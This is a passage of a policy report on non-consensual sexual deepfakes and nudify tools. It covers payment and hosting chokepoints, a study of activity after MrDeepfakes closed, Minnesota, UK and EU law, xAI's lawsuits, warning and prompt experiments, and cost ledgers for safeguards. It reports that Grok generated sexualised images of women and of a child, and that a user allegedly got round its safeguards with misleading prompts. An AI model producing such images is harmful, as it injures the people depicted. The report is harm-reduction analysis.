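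It is hard to tell how many of the sites payment companies still serve. ISD found PayPal's name on 20 of the 181 sites and Square's on 39, but displaying a company's name doesn't prove that a site can take payments through it. A closer look at 28 sites showed that some card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to see what the payments are for. Some sites also accept Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Apple's and Google's payment systems can therefore support tools that the companies' own rules forbid.

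A business can stay open after losing card payments. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) reports that Civitai moved to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew. Cautious payment companies may drop lawful adult businesses along with abusive ones, which would hurt the sex workers who depend on the lawful ones.

Cloudflare, which delivers websites' pages and protects them from attacks, served 104 of the 181 sites, though ISD saw no sign that it knew what they did. Dropping them all could disrupt more than half the sites at once. But operators can move quickly to another provider, and many run several sites, so losing one may not stop them. Hosts would need to coordinate and keep checking, which takes more work than answering a single complaint.

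### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, had more than 650,000 users. It closed in early May 2025 after a service provider it called critical permanently ended service. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether these events reduced activity elsewhere. From November 2024 to September 2025, they followed 4chan and two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Each site has sections for different kinds of pornography, so the researchers could compare the sections used for fakes with the rest.

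#### How synthetic control works

The researchers used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown. The method builds this estimate from a weighted mix of other sections. Comparing posts before and after the shutdown would be misleading, because a section that was already growing would probably have kept growing.

Suppose that before the shutdown, the number of weekly posts in the deepfake section was always close to 60% of the number in one ordinary section plus 40% of the number in another. Afterwards, the ordinary sections get 1,000 and 500 posts a week, so the predicted number for the deepfake section is 800 (0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500). If it gets 1,100, the estimated effect of the shutdown is 300 extra posts a week.

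To test whether chance could explain such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the events had affected it instead. On Website A, after adjusting for how well each prediction had fitted beforehand, posts in the deepfake section departed further from the prediction than posts in any of the 26 ordinary sections. If the events had made no difference and every section was equally likely to show the largest departure, the probability of this result would be 1 in 27, or 0.037.

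| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from prediction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
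| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Some of the increases are large. The increase of 737 posts a week in Website A's deepfake section is nearly half the section's average of about 1,570 over the whole study. On 4chan, the increase is about a third of the average. But only ten boards were suitable for the 4chan test, so its p-value could not fall below 0.100 and could not meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

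According to the paper's summary, activity stayed at or above the predicted level on all three sites. The "Celebrities" section is an exception, though chance could explain its fall. Uploaders on Website B choose their own labels, so some may have stopped using "Celebrities".

The 4chan board isn't only for fakes, so the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for a fake. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

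#### What the study can't separate

The vote and the shutdown came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. It also can't rule out an effect from a British deadline of 16 March 2025, by which websites had to assess their risk of hosting illegal content.

On Website A, posts began to rise above the prediction in mid-March, before either American event, so the shutdown can't have started the rise. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law. When the researchers moved the start of their analysis back to 16 March, the average gap was much the same, at 763 posts a week, so the rise is real.

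An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site came back only three days before the vote. Some of the later increase might reflect how different groups of users returned.

Better AI tools could also have produced this pattern. If image generators improved during 2025, posts would have risen in the sections for fakes but not in those for ordinary pornography, and the difference would have appeared in the synthetic control estimate as an effect of the vote and the shutdown. Comparing these sites with forums for harmless AI art would help test this explanation.

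The size of the increase is another reason to doubt that displacement explains all of it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, which was online for about seven years. That averages roughly 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737. Former MrDeepfakes contributors are therefore unlikely to account for most of the growth, even though MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last months than in its first and one post can contain several videos.

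The study is therefore good evidence that closing the best-known site didn't shrink activity on these three, but much weaker evidence that the closure or the law made it grow. It can't show whether the Take It Down Act's removal rules work, because they took effect in May 2026, eight months after the data end. It also didn't measure the benefit to women whose fakes were only on MrDeepfakes and who no longer had to ask the site to remove them.

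Displacement has happened before. MrDeepfakes opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018. In other studies that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, some bans reduced activity on the original platform, and others led users to regroup elsewhere. A ban is more likely to help if the people it removes can't easily find each other again.

### Matching uploads without waiting for a report

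A platform that runs hash matching on every upload can block a copy before anyone sees it, without waiting for the target to report it. The platform pays for the computing and for staff to handle mistakes.

Automatic checks would be especially useful on sites like 4chan, where posts disappear within days. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that a removal request there may arrive after the post is gone, when people may have already saved the image. But the sites that most need such checks may be the least willing to run them. As far as the researchers could tell, Website A ignores all removal requests.

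Some people object to platforms scanning everything their users upload. Fingerprint matching is less intrusive than software that classifies what a picture shows, because it only checks whether the picture is on the list. But the list can be wrong. If someone adds a performer's lawful photo, every platform that uses the list may block it, and she may not learn why. She would need a way to find out and a single place to appeal.

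Scanning private messages is harder to justify. If a service encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, it would have to check pictures on the user's phone before sending them. Once that system existed, a government could demand that the service use it to find other things, such as political images. A platform can avoid this danger by checking only public posts, but it will then miss fakes that classmates share in a group chat.

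### The law in December 2026

#### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota is the first US state to ban nudify technology. Its law bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture. According to the official summary, Davis and Pampuch's *Nudification technology* (2026), the ban doesn't apply to tools that need substantial technological or artistic skill, which would presumably exempt manual photo editing. Victims can sue, and the state can seek penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

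Other states set a different test. Ding and colleagues read Tennessee's law as covering tools designed to make these images, and Arkansas's as covering generators that people have used to make them, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The owner of a well-protected chatbot that fails once in a million edits would probably not be liable under either law. In Minnesota, the owner might be liable for every failure. If the chatbot edited two million photos of people there in a month, it would fail about twice, and the owner could face penalties of up to $1 million.

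The law took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI had sued five days earlier, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) quotes the company calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The US Justice Department supported xAI.

A federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the law in July and again in September. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) explains that he didn't decide whether it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He found that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, and said it had waited too long to ask for emergency help. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons. Neither court has ruled on the free-speech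 question, and the hold still appears to be in place.

People with little sympathy for xAI also argue that the ban is too broad. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, says people should shun nudify apps but calls the law badly drafted. He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's highest court upheld in 2020. That law applied only if the person shown hadn't consented and the sharer acted intentionally, and it had seven exemptions, including for medical treatment and education.

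Under the version of the new law that the Minnesota House of Representatives printed as the bill *H. F. No. 1606*, a tool's legality depends instead on whether it adds a realistic intimate body part that wasn't in the original photo. A tool that let a woman make such a picture of herself could therefore be illegal.

The law could reasonably make no exception for consent, because an app has no reliable way to check it. If the law allowed consensual edits, an operator could keep running by asking users to tick a box. ISD found nudify bots on Telegram whose terms required consent, but none seemed to check for it.

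Minnesota also defends the law as a response to child sexual abuse material, saying it had acted against a "staggering amount" of it from products like Grok Imagine, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Masnick replies that this material was already illegal and that the new law isn't limited to children. A narrower law might ban tools designed or marketed for undressing people and require reasonable safeguards from other toolmakers. It would be easier to defend in court, but victims would have to argue about what counts as reasonable.

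#### British offences and Ofcom's duties

Britain has gone further than most US states in regulating toolmakers. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to provide nudify tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images after a report. Britain also has offences for individuals who create, request or share such images.

The Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines to assess and reduce the risk that people will use them for illegal content, and to remove such content once they know about it. Ofcom enforces these duties, and its guidance on the safety of women and girls advises larger and riskier services to use fingerprint matching instead of relying on reports. But ISD, writing in mid-2026, describes this guidance as non-statutory, and the public can't see companies' assessments of the risk from fake images.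 Ofcom plans to report on companies' progress by mid-2027.

App stores don't have to carry out the risk assessments that the Act requires of social networks and search engines, even though people have downloaded nudify apps from these stores hundreds of millions of times worldwide. ISD recommends bringing app stores fully within the Act.

Enforcement will be difficult. Since July 2025, British law has required websites that host pornography to check users' ages. On 1 April 2026, people in Britain could reach 163 of the 181 nudify sites, and only two of those had a real age check. One of the busiest is registered in both England and Belize, and its terms specify Estonian law. The count predates the new offence, so repeating it would show whether the Crime and Policing Act has made these sites harder to reach.

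#### EU action

The EU's ban on nudify tools took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently to show results. It fills part of the gap that Shultz and colleagues criticised, because it applies before anyone has posted a fake.

Large app stores also have duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Apple and Google publish assessments that describe how they detect harmful apps and make developers follow their rules. ISD suggests that Britain could learn from this system. But the system hasn't kept nudify tools out of Europe. The ten most used tools in the researchers' count were available there, and most people reach them through websites, which app stores don't control.

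### Costs passed on to users

Companies can pass some of these costs on to their users. Suppose a service with five million users makes 10 million pictures a day and spends a tenth of a cent checking each one. That comes to $10,000 a day, or a fifth of a cent per user. By comparison, the target in the earlier example needed more than 13 hours to report 40 copies of one fake.

Lost features may matter more to users than higher prices. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. If a company avoids legal risk by switching off all edits of people, users also lose harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from a wedding photo. Small developers may find it cheaper to leave a state than to build a reliable check, which would give large companies more of the market.

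Some of the burden could also return to the people the rules protect. A company might let users edit a photo only after they prove they are the person in it, for instance with a face scan. Most women who never use the tool would be safer without having to do anything, but a woman who wants to change the background of her own portrait would have to give the company her biometric data.

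## Moving the burden to perpetrators

Rules for toolmakers place little burden on the person who wants a fake. If one tool blocks his request, he loses a few minutes and can try another. Other measures target him directly, ranging from messages meant to make him reconsider to prison sentences. Which of these might stop him depends partly on why he wants the fake.

### Who makes sexual deepfakes, and why

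Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. Of these, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-made sexual image of someone without consent. The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. (The three samples were about equal in size, so a simple average would be 4.1%. The researchers probably weighted the total by population, which makes the US count most.)

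People who made the images most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, while those who shared them most often called it fun or a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers did it for money. The target was most often a current or former sexual partner.

"It was a joke" is also the most comfortable answer to give. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* describes interviews in which many perpetrators called their behaviour a joke, blamed the victim or the technology, or denied the harm, so some survey respondents who said they were joking may have had worse motives. The survey could also overstate how common the behaviour is, because a few careless respondents can noticeably inflate the figure for something rare. More sharers said their images showed men (56%) than women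 (41%), which is odd because the fakes that researchers find online overwhelmingly show women.

No study appears to have tested whether different measures work on people with different motives, so the matches below are only plausible guesses.

| Motive | What might reach him | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenting | A warning when he searches for a tool | He can dismiss it in a second |
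| Joking or showing off | A prompt before he posts; visible rules | His friends may still applaud |
| Destroying a reputation | Tracing, suspension, prosecution | He may use an anonymous account or a tool that keeps no records |
| Money | Cutting off payments; prosecution | He may live in another country |

People who make sexual deepfakes to show off may well have an audience. Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that about a quarter of 1,700 people surveyed in England and Wales thought it acceptable to view, make, share or sell them without consent, or felt neutral about it.

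### Asking people to reconsider

Twitter tested a prompt for people who post in anger and might regret it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 219,052 users between 26 February and 8 April 2021. When someone in the treatment group tried to send a reply that Twitter's software classified as offensive, the app showed the text again and let the user edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

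Over the six weeks, users in the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the control group. The total number of replies didn't fall, so there was no sign that the prompt discouraged people from replying in general.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. When the researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals, they judged only 37% to be less offensive. Some users had just put asterisks in a swear word, and 3% of the edits made the reply worse. Overall, about one prompt in six led to a milder reply or none.

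The fall in offensive replies was smaller than that partly because many of them never triggered a prompt. The control group sent about 680,000 offensive replies, but only about 226,000 met all the conditions for a prompt. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, which limited the annoyance but meant that someone sending 30 insults in an evening could send most of them without interruption.

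The prompt had some effect on later behaviour. About 12.9% fewer users in the treatment group wrote five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. (The paper's discussion gives this figure as 20%, which doesn't match its table.) But users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at later ones. Twitter funded the study and employed all three researchers, but the random assignment and the size of the experiment make the main result fairly convincing.

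If the effect were the same for everyone, a woman who would have received 1,000 offensive replies would receive about 936. That is a small improvement, but she doesn't have to do anything to get it. The effect on fake images could be even smaller, because someone who has found a photo, run it through a nudify tool and saved the result has already had several chances to reconsider.

#### Later tests

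Later studies give mixed results. *Key to Kindness* (2024) tested prompts built into a phone's keyboard. Messages became less toxic after a prompt but not in the control group. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered an imitation social network. None of the seven types of message significantly changed how participants engaged with harmful content. A general appeal on entry may come too early to affect a particular post, though the two studies also measured different things.

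In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried a longer conversation. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 893 Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed, and randomly assigned most of them to talk with an AI chatbot about their behaviour. About a fifth of the conversations included some self-reflection, and some participants expressed remorse. But the chatbot group's toxic behaviour over the next month didn't differ significantly from that of a control group that had agreed to take part but didn't talk to the chatbot.

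Only 12% of the people contacted responded, and those who had been more hostile before were less likely to have a constructive conversation. A newer chatbot might be more persuasive, but it would still have to get the most hostile people to talk.

### Posting the rules

A platform can also tell people what it forbids before they write anything. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment in Reddit's science community, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, software placed the rules at the top of a random selection of 2,190 discussions. Newcomers' comments became 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number of newcomers' comments rose by 70% on average.

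The combination can leave moderators with more bad comments to remove. In the month before the experiment, they removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. If that rate held without posted rules, 52 of every 100 comments would break the rules and 48 would stay up. With the rules posted, those 100 comments would become 170, of which about 75 would break the rules and 95 would stay up. The discussion would be better on average, but anyone who reads every comment would see about 23 more bad ones before moderators remove them.

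The effect also depended on the type of discussion. In an early analysis, Matias found that posted rules reduced newcomers' comments by 65.5% in live question-and-answer sessions with scientists but increased them by 59% elsewhere. Scientists in those sessions may have received fewer insults but also far fewer questions.

The study counted every kind of rule-breaking, including jokes and off-topic remarks, so it doesn't show how much harassment fell. It also can't show whether the rules changed people's behaviour or attracted different people. The civility reminders in the smaller Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues had no detectable effect.

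Reddit later tested a more specific version, which checks a draft against the community's rules while the user is writing. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities to have this feature or not. Those who had it submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. Because many of the rules concerned matters such as ending a title with a question mark, the results are evidence that people follow instructions, but not that harassers stop harassing.

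At the same moment, a platform could ask anyone uploading a sexual image to confirm that the person shown had agreed. A determined harasser would lie, but he would find it harder to claim later that he had misunderstood the rules.

### Warnings on searches

The most relevant experiment on warnings involved men who were willing to trade sexual images of women. Australian researchers built a bodybuilding website with fake adverts for a site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. According to *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 528 men clicked through, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. Of the men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the fake site. Among those who first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, 43% did. When the warning included an animation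 of a man being arrested after uploading an image, 38% did.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime prevention programmes, rates such warnings "effective" based on this trial and an earlier one. In the earlier trial, 48% of men who saw a warning about possible arrest tried to enter a fake "barely legal" pornography site, compared with 73% of those who saw no warning.

Some of the effect may come from the interruption rather than the warning. Men in the warning groups had an extra page to get past, and some people leave a website at every additional click. A fairer comparison would show the control group a page with a neutral message. The trials also measured only attempts to enter, so they can't show how many men would have uploaded a picture or how many went looking for another site.

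#### Warnings on a real site

Pornhub began showing a warning in the UK in early 2021 to people who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that referred them to an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022. The share was 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for most of the month.

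This pattern suggests that the chatbot helped, but Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording twice in the preceding months. The researchers had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't measure the warning's own effect. About 82% of the browsing sessions with a warning had only one, which they interpret as a sign that people stopped. Some of those people might have searched only once anyway, and others may have continued on another site.

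The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, but the researchers traced only 68 helpline calls or chats to the project. Better wording may increase such numbers. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues varied the text of warnings on a dark-web search engine for 140 days and found that the content affected how many people looked for help (*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*).

In interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, offenders who had seen online warnings said they ignored them or closed the page. But people who stopped because of a warning would be unlikely to appear in a study of offenders, so the interviews show only that warnings don't stop everyone.

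#### What warnings could do about nudify tools

In a 2025 letter quoted by Ding and colleagues, 47 US attorneys general complained to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo that searches for terms such as "undress apps" produced no warnings. Such warnings would mostly reach people who are curious or experimenting, and the women in their photos would not have to do anything.

A search warning would have a limited effect because only about a quarter of visits to the busiest nudify sites come from search engines. In the Australian trial, the warnings reduced attempts to enter by 28 to 37%. If a search warning worked equally well, total visits would fall by about 7 to 9%. Regular users who type in the address would not see it.

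### Suspending and tracing accounts

A suspension hurts a user with 50,000 followers much more than one who opened an account that morning. Suspensions also work only if the platform imposes them. In the 2024 audit of X, the site suspended accounts after copyright complaints but took no action against accounts reported for non-consensual nudity.

In the research that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review, banning whole communities reduced activity and made it harder for the groups to attract members, but sometimes left smaller and more extreme groups behind. The closure of MrDeepfakes didn't reduce activity on the three other sites studied.

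The police have to identify a perpetrator before he can be punished outside the platform. A company that runs its own image generator can record which account requested each picture and keep a fingerprint of the result. If the picture later appears in a school's group chat, the company can look up the fingerprint and give the police the account's payment details and IP address, which can identify an internet connection. This doesn't work for an open model on a home computer, and an edited picture may no longer match. The company also has to keep records about everyone's pictures, including those made by people who have done nothing wrong.

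xAI has published some figures on enforcement. In a July 2026 court filing quoted by Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, the company says that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports. It says these led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports.

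That doesn't mean a perpetrator has a one in 300 chance of arrest, because one person can generate many reports, some suspects live abroad, and investigations take months. The figures are also a poor guide to fakes of adults, which the center doesn't handle.

Records help only if a company hands them over. A woman from Wyoming alleges in a lawsuit that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photo of her at age 11. She also alleges that xAI reported the case but sent only the original photo, then did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the IP address. If that is true, investigators had to work without information that could have identified him quickly.

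### What a prosecution or lawsuit asks of the target

Criminal penalties and damages fall on the perpetrator, but the target often has to do much of the work of securing them. She saves the evidence, files a report and explains to an officer what the picture shows. If the case reaches court, she may have to testify and face the man who made the picture. In the UN Women survey, only one in ten of the women who went to the police said charges followed.

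She also has to prove who did it. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) notes that partners and former partners are the most common perpetrators of image-based sexual abuse, so she may have good reason to suspect a former boyfriend, but she still has to prove that he controlled an anonymous account.

A civil lawsuit gives the target more control but also costs her more. If she pays a lawyer $30,000 and wins $100,000 from a perpetrator who has only $10,000, she ends up losing $20,000. A company can usually pay a judgment, which is one reason targets sue the maker of the AI tool instead.

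Suing can also draw attention to the images. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI under her own name in January 2026 after her requests for removal failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The lead plaintiff in a proposed class action is anonymous. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports her account of waking up to find that Grok had turned a clothed photo of her into a bikini picture. It stayed up for three days while she missed work trying to get it removed and worried that her colleagues would see it. A pseudonym protects her from some of the publicity, but she still has to tell lawyers, and perhaps a court, about the picture.

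Good records could spare targets part of this work. If a generator's logs show the account, the uploaded photo and the instruction, the target may only have to confirm that she is the person in the photo and didn't consent. Prosecutors could also proceed without waiting for her complaint, although some women may prefer to decide for themselves whether there is a case.

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

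On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a 67-year-old South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI alleges that he used two accounts between December 2025 and February 2026 to turn ordinary photos of adults and children into sexual images. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the lawsuit as one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material.

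The company has a reasonable complaint. If the allegations are true, the user chose the photos, wrote the instructions and broke terms of service that forbid undressing real people. Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do.

People in the pictures are also suing xAI, and the company argues that he should pay what those lawsuits cost it. It relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, under which a user agrees to cover losses that his conduct causes the company. The complaint, quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses him of writing misleading prompts to get around its safeguards.

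Masnick objects that Elon Musk had publicly promoted the same kind of editing with a picture of himself in a bikini. One user's misleading prompts also can't explain why Grok made so many sexualised images of women in early January.

The indemnity probably gives xAI little financial protection. If a court ordered xAI to pay victims $10 million and the man could reimburse $200,000, the company would still bear 98% of the cost. xAI could save much more by arguing that the user alone was responsible, because if courts accepted that argument, it might owe the victims nothing. The victims would then have to recover their losses from individual users, most of whom couldn't pay.

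The lawsuit could even leave the victims with less, because any money xAI collects from the man is no longer available to them. A court could avoid this by making sure the victims are paid first.

Criminal cases against users can also delay claims against the company. KQED reports that xAI asked a federal judge in San José to move the proposed class action to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. A pause can be justified, for example to protect a defendant's right to silence, but it would make the women wait longer for a decision on xAI's own responsibility. Moving the case to Texas could also mean more travel and new lawyers for them.

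A court can hold both the user and the company that made the tool responsible, finding that he deliberately made the images and that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against people like him.

### Do penalties deter people?

Nobody has good evidence on whether criminal penalties reduce the number of fakes. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in ten countries, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. Because some of them lived in countries with specific laws against this, the paper concludes that the laws are inadequate to deter people. But even if a law halved the number of perpetrators, a survey would still find some. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many there would have been without the law.

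The 2026 survey can't settle this either, because it covered what people had done since they turned 18. The British figure of 6.1% therefore includes things they did before Britain introduced its current offences. Researchers could detect a change by asking every year about the past 12 months. Shultz's comparison of countries with and without deepfake laws doesn't resolve the question.

Some perpetrators are arrested and given long sentences, as in James Strahler's case, but none of the perpetrators interviewed for Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* had faced legal consequences. The interviews show that some people make these images without being punished, and their friends may know. But they don't show how rare punishment is, because people who have escaped it may be more willing to be interviewed.

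Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Heavier sentences could even backfire in schools, because a girl who wants a classmate to delete a fake and leave her alone may hesitate to report him if she thinks he could go to prison.

The Australian warning trials suggest a cheaper approach, which is to warn people when they are about to break the law. Operators of nudify sites have no reason to do this, but search engines, app stores and general-purpose chatbots could. Someone who thinks of making a fake as an experiment or a joke may first learn from the warning that it is a crime.

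## Counting who pays in a safety evaluation

A warning that stops someone from making a fake photo of a woman requires nothing from her, while getting a fake removed can take her days. An evaluation that counts only abusive incidents credits both safeguards equally. It can also count a fall in incidents as success when they fell because women withdrew.

Suppose a platform advises women who have suffered harassment to post less, and compares the figures a year later.

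| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive incidents | 500 | 300 | −40% |
| Targets' posts | 10,000 | 4,000 | −60% |
| Incidents per 1,000 posts | 50 | 75 | +50% |

The platform could announce a 40% fall in abuse even though posting seems to have become riskier. The last row shows the exposure-adjusted rate, which is the number of abusive incidents divided by the amount of participation.

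Criminologists have found a similar pattern in street crime. Overall recorded crime in the US fell in 2020, when many people stayed at home. But Penn Today reports that Aaron Chalfin and Maxim Massenkoff found that people who went out faced a 15 to 30% higher risk of robbery and assault in public places than before. Chalfin pointed out that the chance of an attack was still very small.

The exposure-adjusted rate can also be misleading. Suppose the 10,000 posts came from two groups. Women who write about politics posted 4,000 times and suffered 300 incidents, a rate of 75 per 1,000. Women who write about other subjects posted 6,000 times and suffered 200 incidents, a rate of about 33. If the second group leaves and nothing changes for the first, the platform gets the figures in the table. The overall rate has risen by half, although nobody who stayed faces more abuse per post. To distinguish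 a rise in abuse from a change in who is posting, an evaluation needs a rate for each group and a record of who left.

The number of posts is also a poor measure of exposure to some kinds of abuse. A nudify tool needs only one photo, so a politician who posts half as often is hardly safer from a fake. For fakes, a better measure is incidents per 1,000 people per year.

Most current figures on fakes can't be adjusted for exposure. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement or studies of whole populations. The OECD's database, one of these, shows a large rise since 2021 in monthly incidents involving AI-generated content. The rise could reflect more abuse, more attention to it or both, and it doesn't show how many people have stopped posting.

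### A ledger for each group

The exposure-adjusted rate can show whether taking part has become safer, but not what the safeguard costs. An evaluation could add a ledger that works out the following sum separately for each group:

net benefit = harm averted − (time + money + personal data + distress + lost participation + wrongful blocking)

Each entry compares the world with the safeguard to the world without it. If women already post less because of harassment, that loss doesn't count against the safeguard. If the safeguard brings some of them back, the entry for lost participation becomes negative, which raises the net benefit.

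The table shows the ledger for two safeguards, with invented amounts in thousands of pounds. Under the first, targets must find and report every copy of a fake. Under the second, the platform checks every upload against a list of known fakes.

| | Reporting: targets | Reporting: other users | Reporting: companies | Upload checks: targets | Upload checks: other users | Upload checks: companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
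| Harm averted | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | −30 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Money | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Personal data | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distress | −20 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost participation | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongful blocking | 0 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Net benefit** | **30** | **−5** | **−5** | **80** | **−20** | **−40** |

Both safeguards prevent the same harm and have a total net benefit of 20. But targets gain 30 from reporting and 80 from upload checks, while companies and other users do better under reporting.

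Targets can gain overall even when some of them lose. Suppose the reporting columns cover 100 targets, each of whom avoids £1,000 of harm. Their combined burden is £70,000, and ten women with hundreds of copies to report bear half of it. Each of those ten spends £3,500 to avoid £1,000 of harm and would have been better off ignoring the form.

Putting everything in pounds is the weakest part of the method. If an evaluator valued time at people's wages, 13 hours of reporting would cost about £200 for a woman who earns £15 an hour and £2,000 for one who earns £150. Saving the second woman's time would seem to matter ten times as much. It is safer to report the hours themselves, along with the number of identity documents people handed over and how often they had to look at the image again. Readers can then see which conclusions depend on the prices.

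The evaluator also has to decide whose gains count. A strict economic analysis might include the pleasure that viewers get from a fake. Including it would be hard to justify to the woman shown in the fake, and the table leaves it out.

### Who should pay

#### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could avoid that cost most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

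Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, apply this idea to deepfakes. In theory the cheapest avoider is the person who uploads the fake, because not uploading it costs him nothing, while a platform has to pay for software and staff to find it. But he is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the threat of damages may not deter him, and Spier and Van Loo therefore want platforms to bear some of the liability. They consider the case strongest when the victims are "involuntary bystanders", whom a fake can harm even if they have never used the platform. A platform may protect its users to keep them, but it has little financial reason to protect bystanders who aren't customers.

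Platforms can take on much of this work when the law gives them a reason. YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated. Spier and Van Loo attribute the stricter copyright rules partly to Hollywood's political influence, which the victims of other online harms lacked. Copyright is an imperfect comparison, because recognising a known song is easier than recognising a new fake.

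Not everyone agrees about who the cheapest avoider is. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* says it is usually social media users, and only sometimes the platform. But "users" can mean both the man who posts a fake and the woman in it, and it matters a great deal which of them has to act. For advanced AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing scholarly consensus, with various caveats, that developers are the cheapest avoiders, rather than users or operators. The paper doesn't defend that view itself, and it focuses mainly on catastrophic accidents, not harassment.

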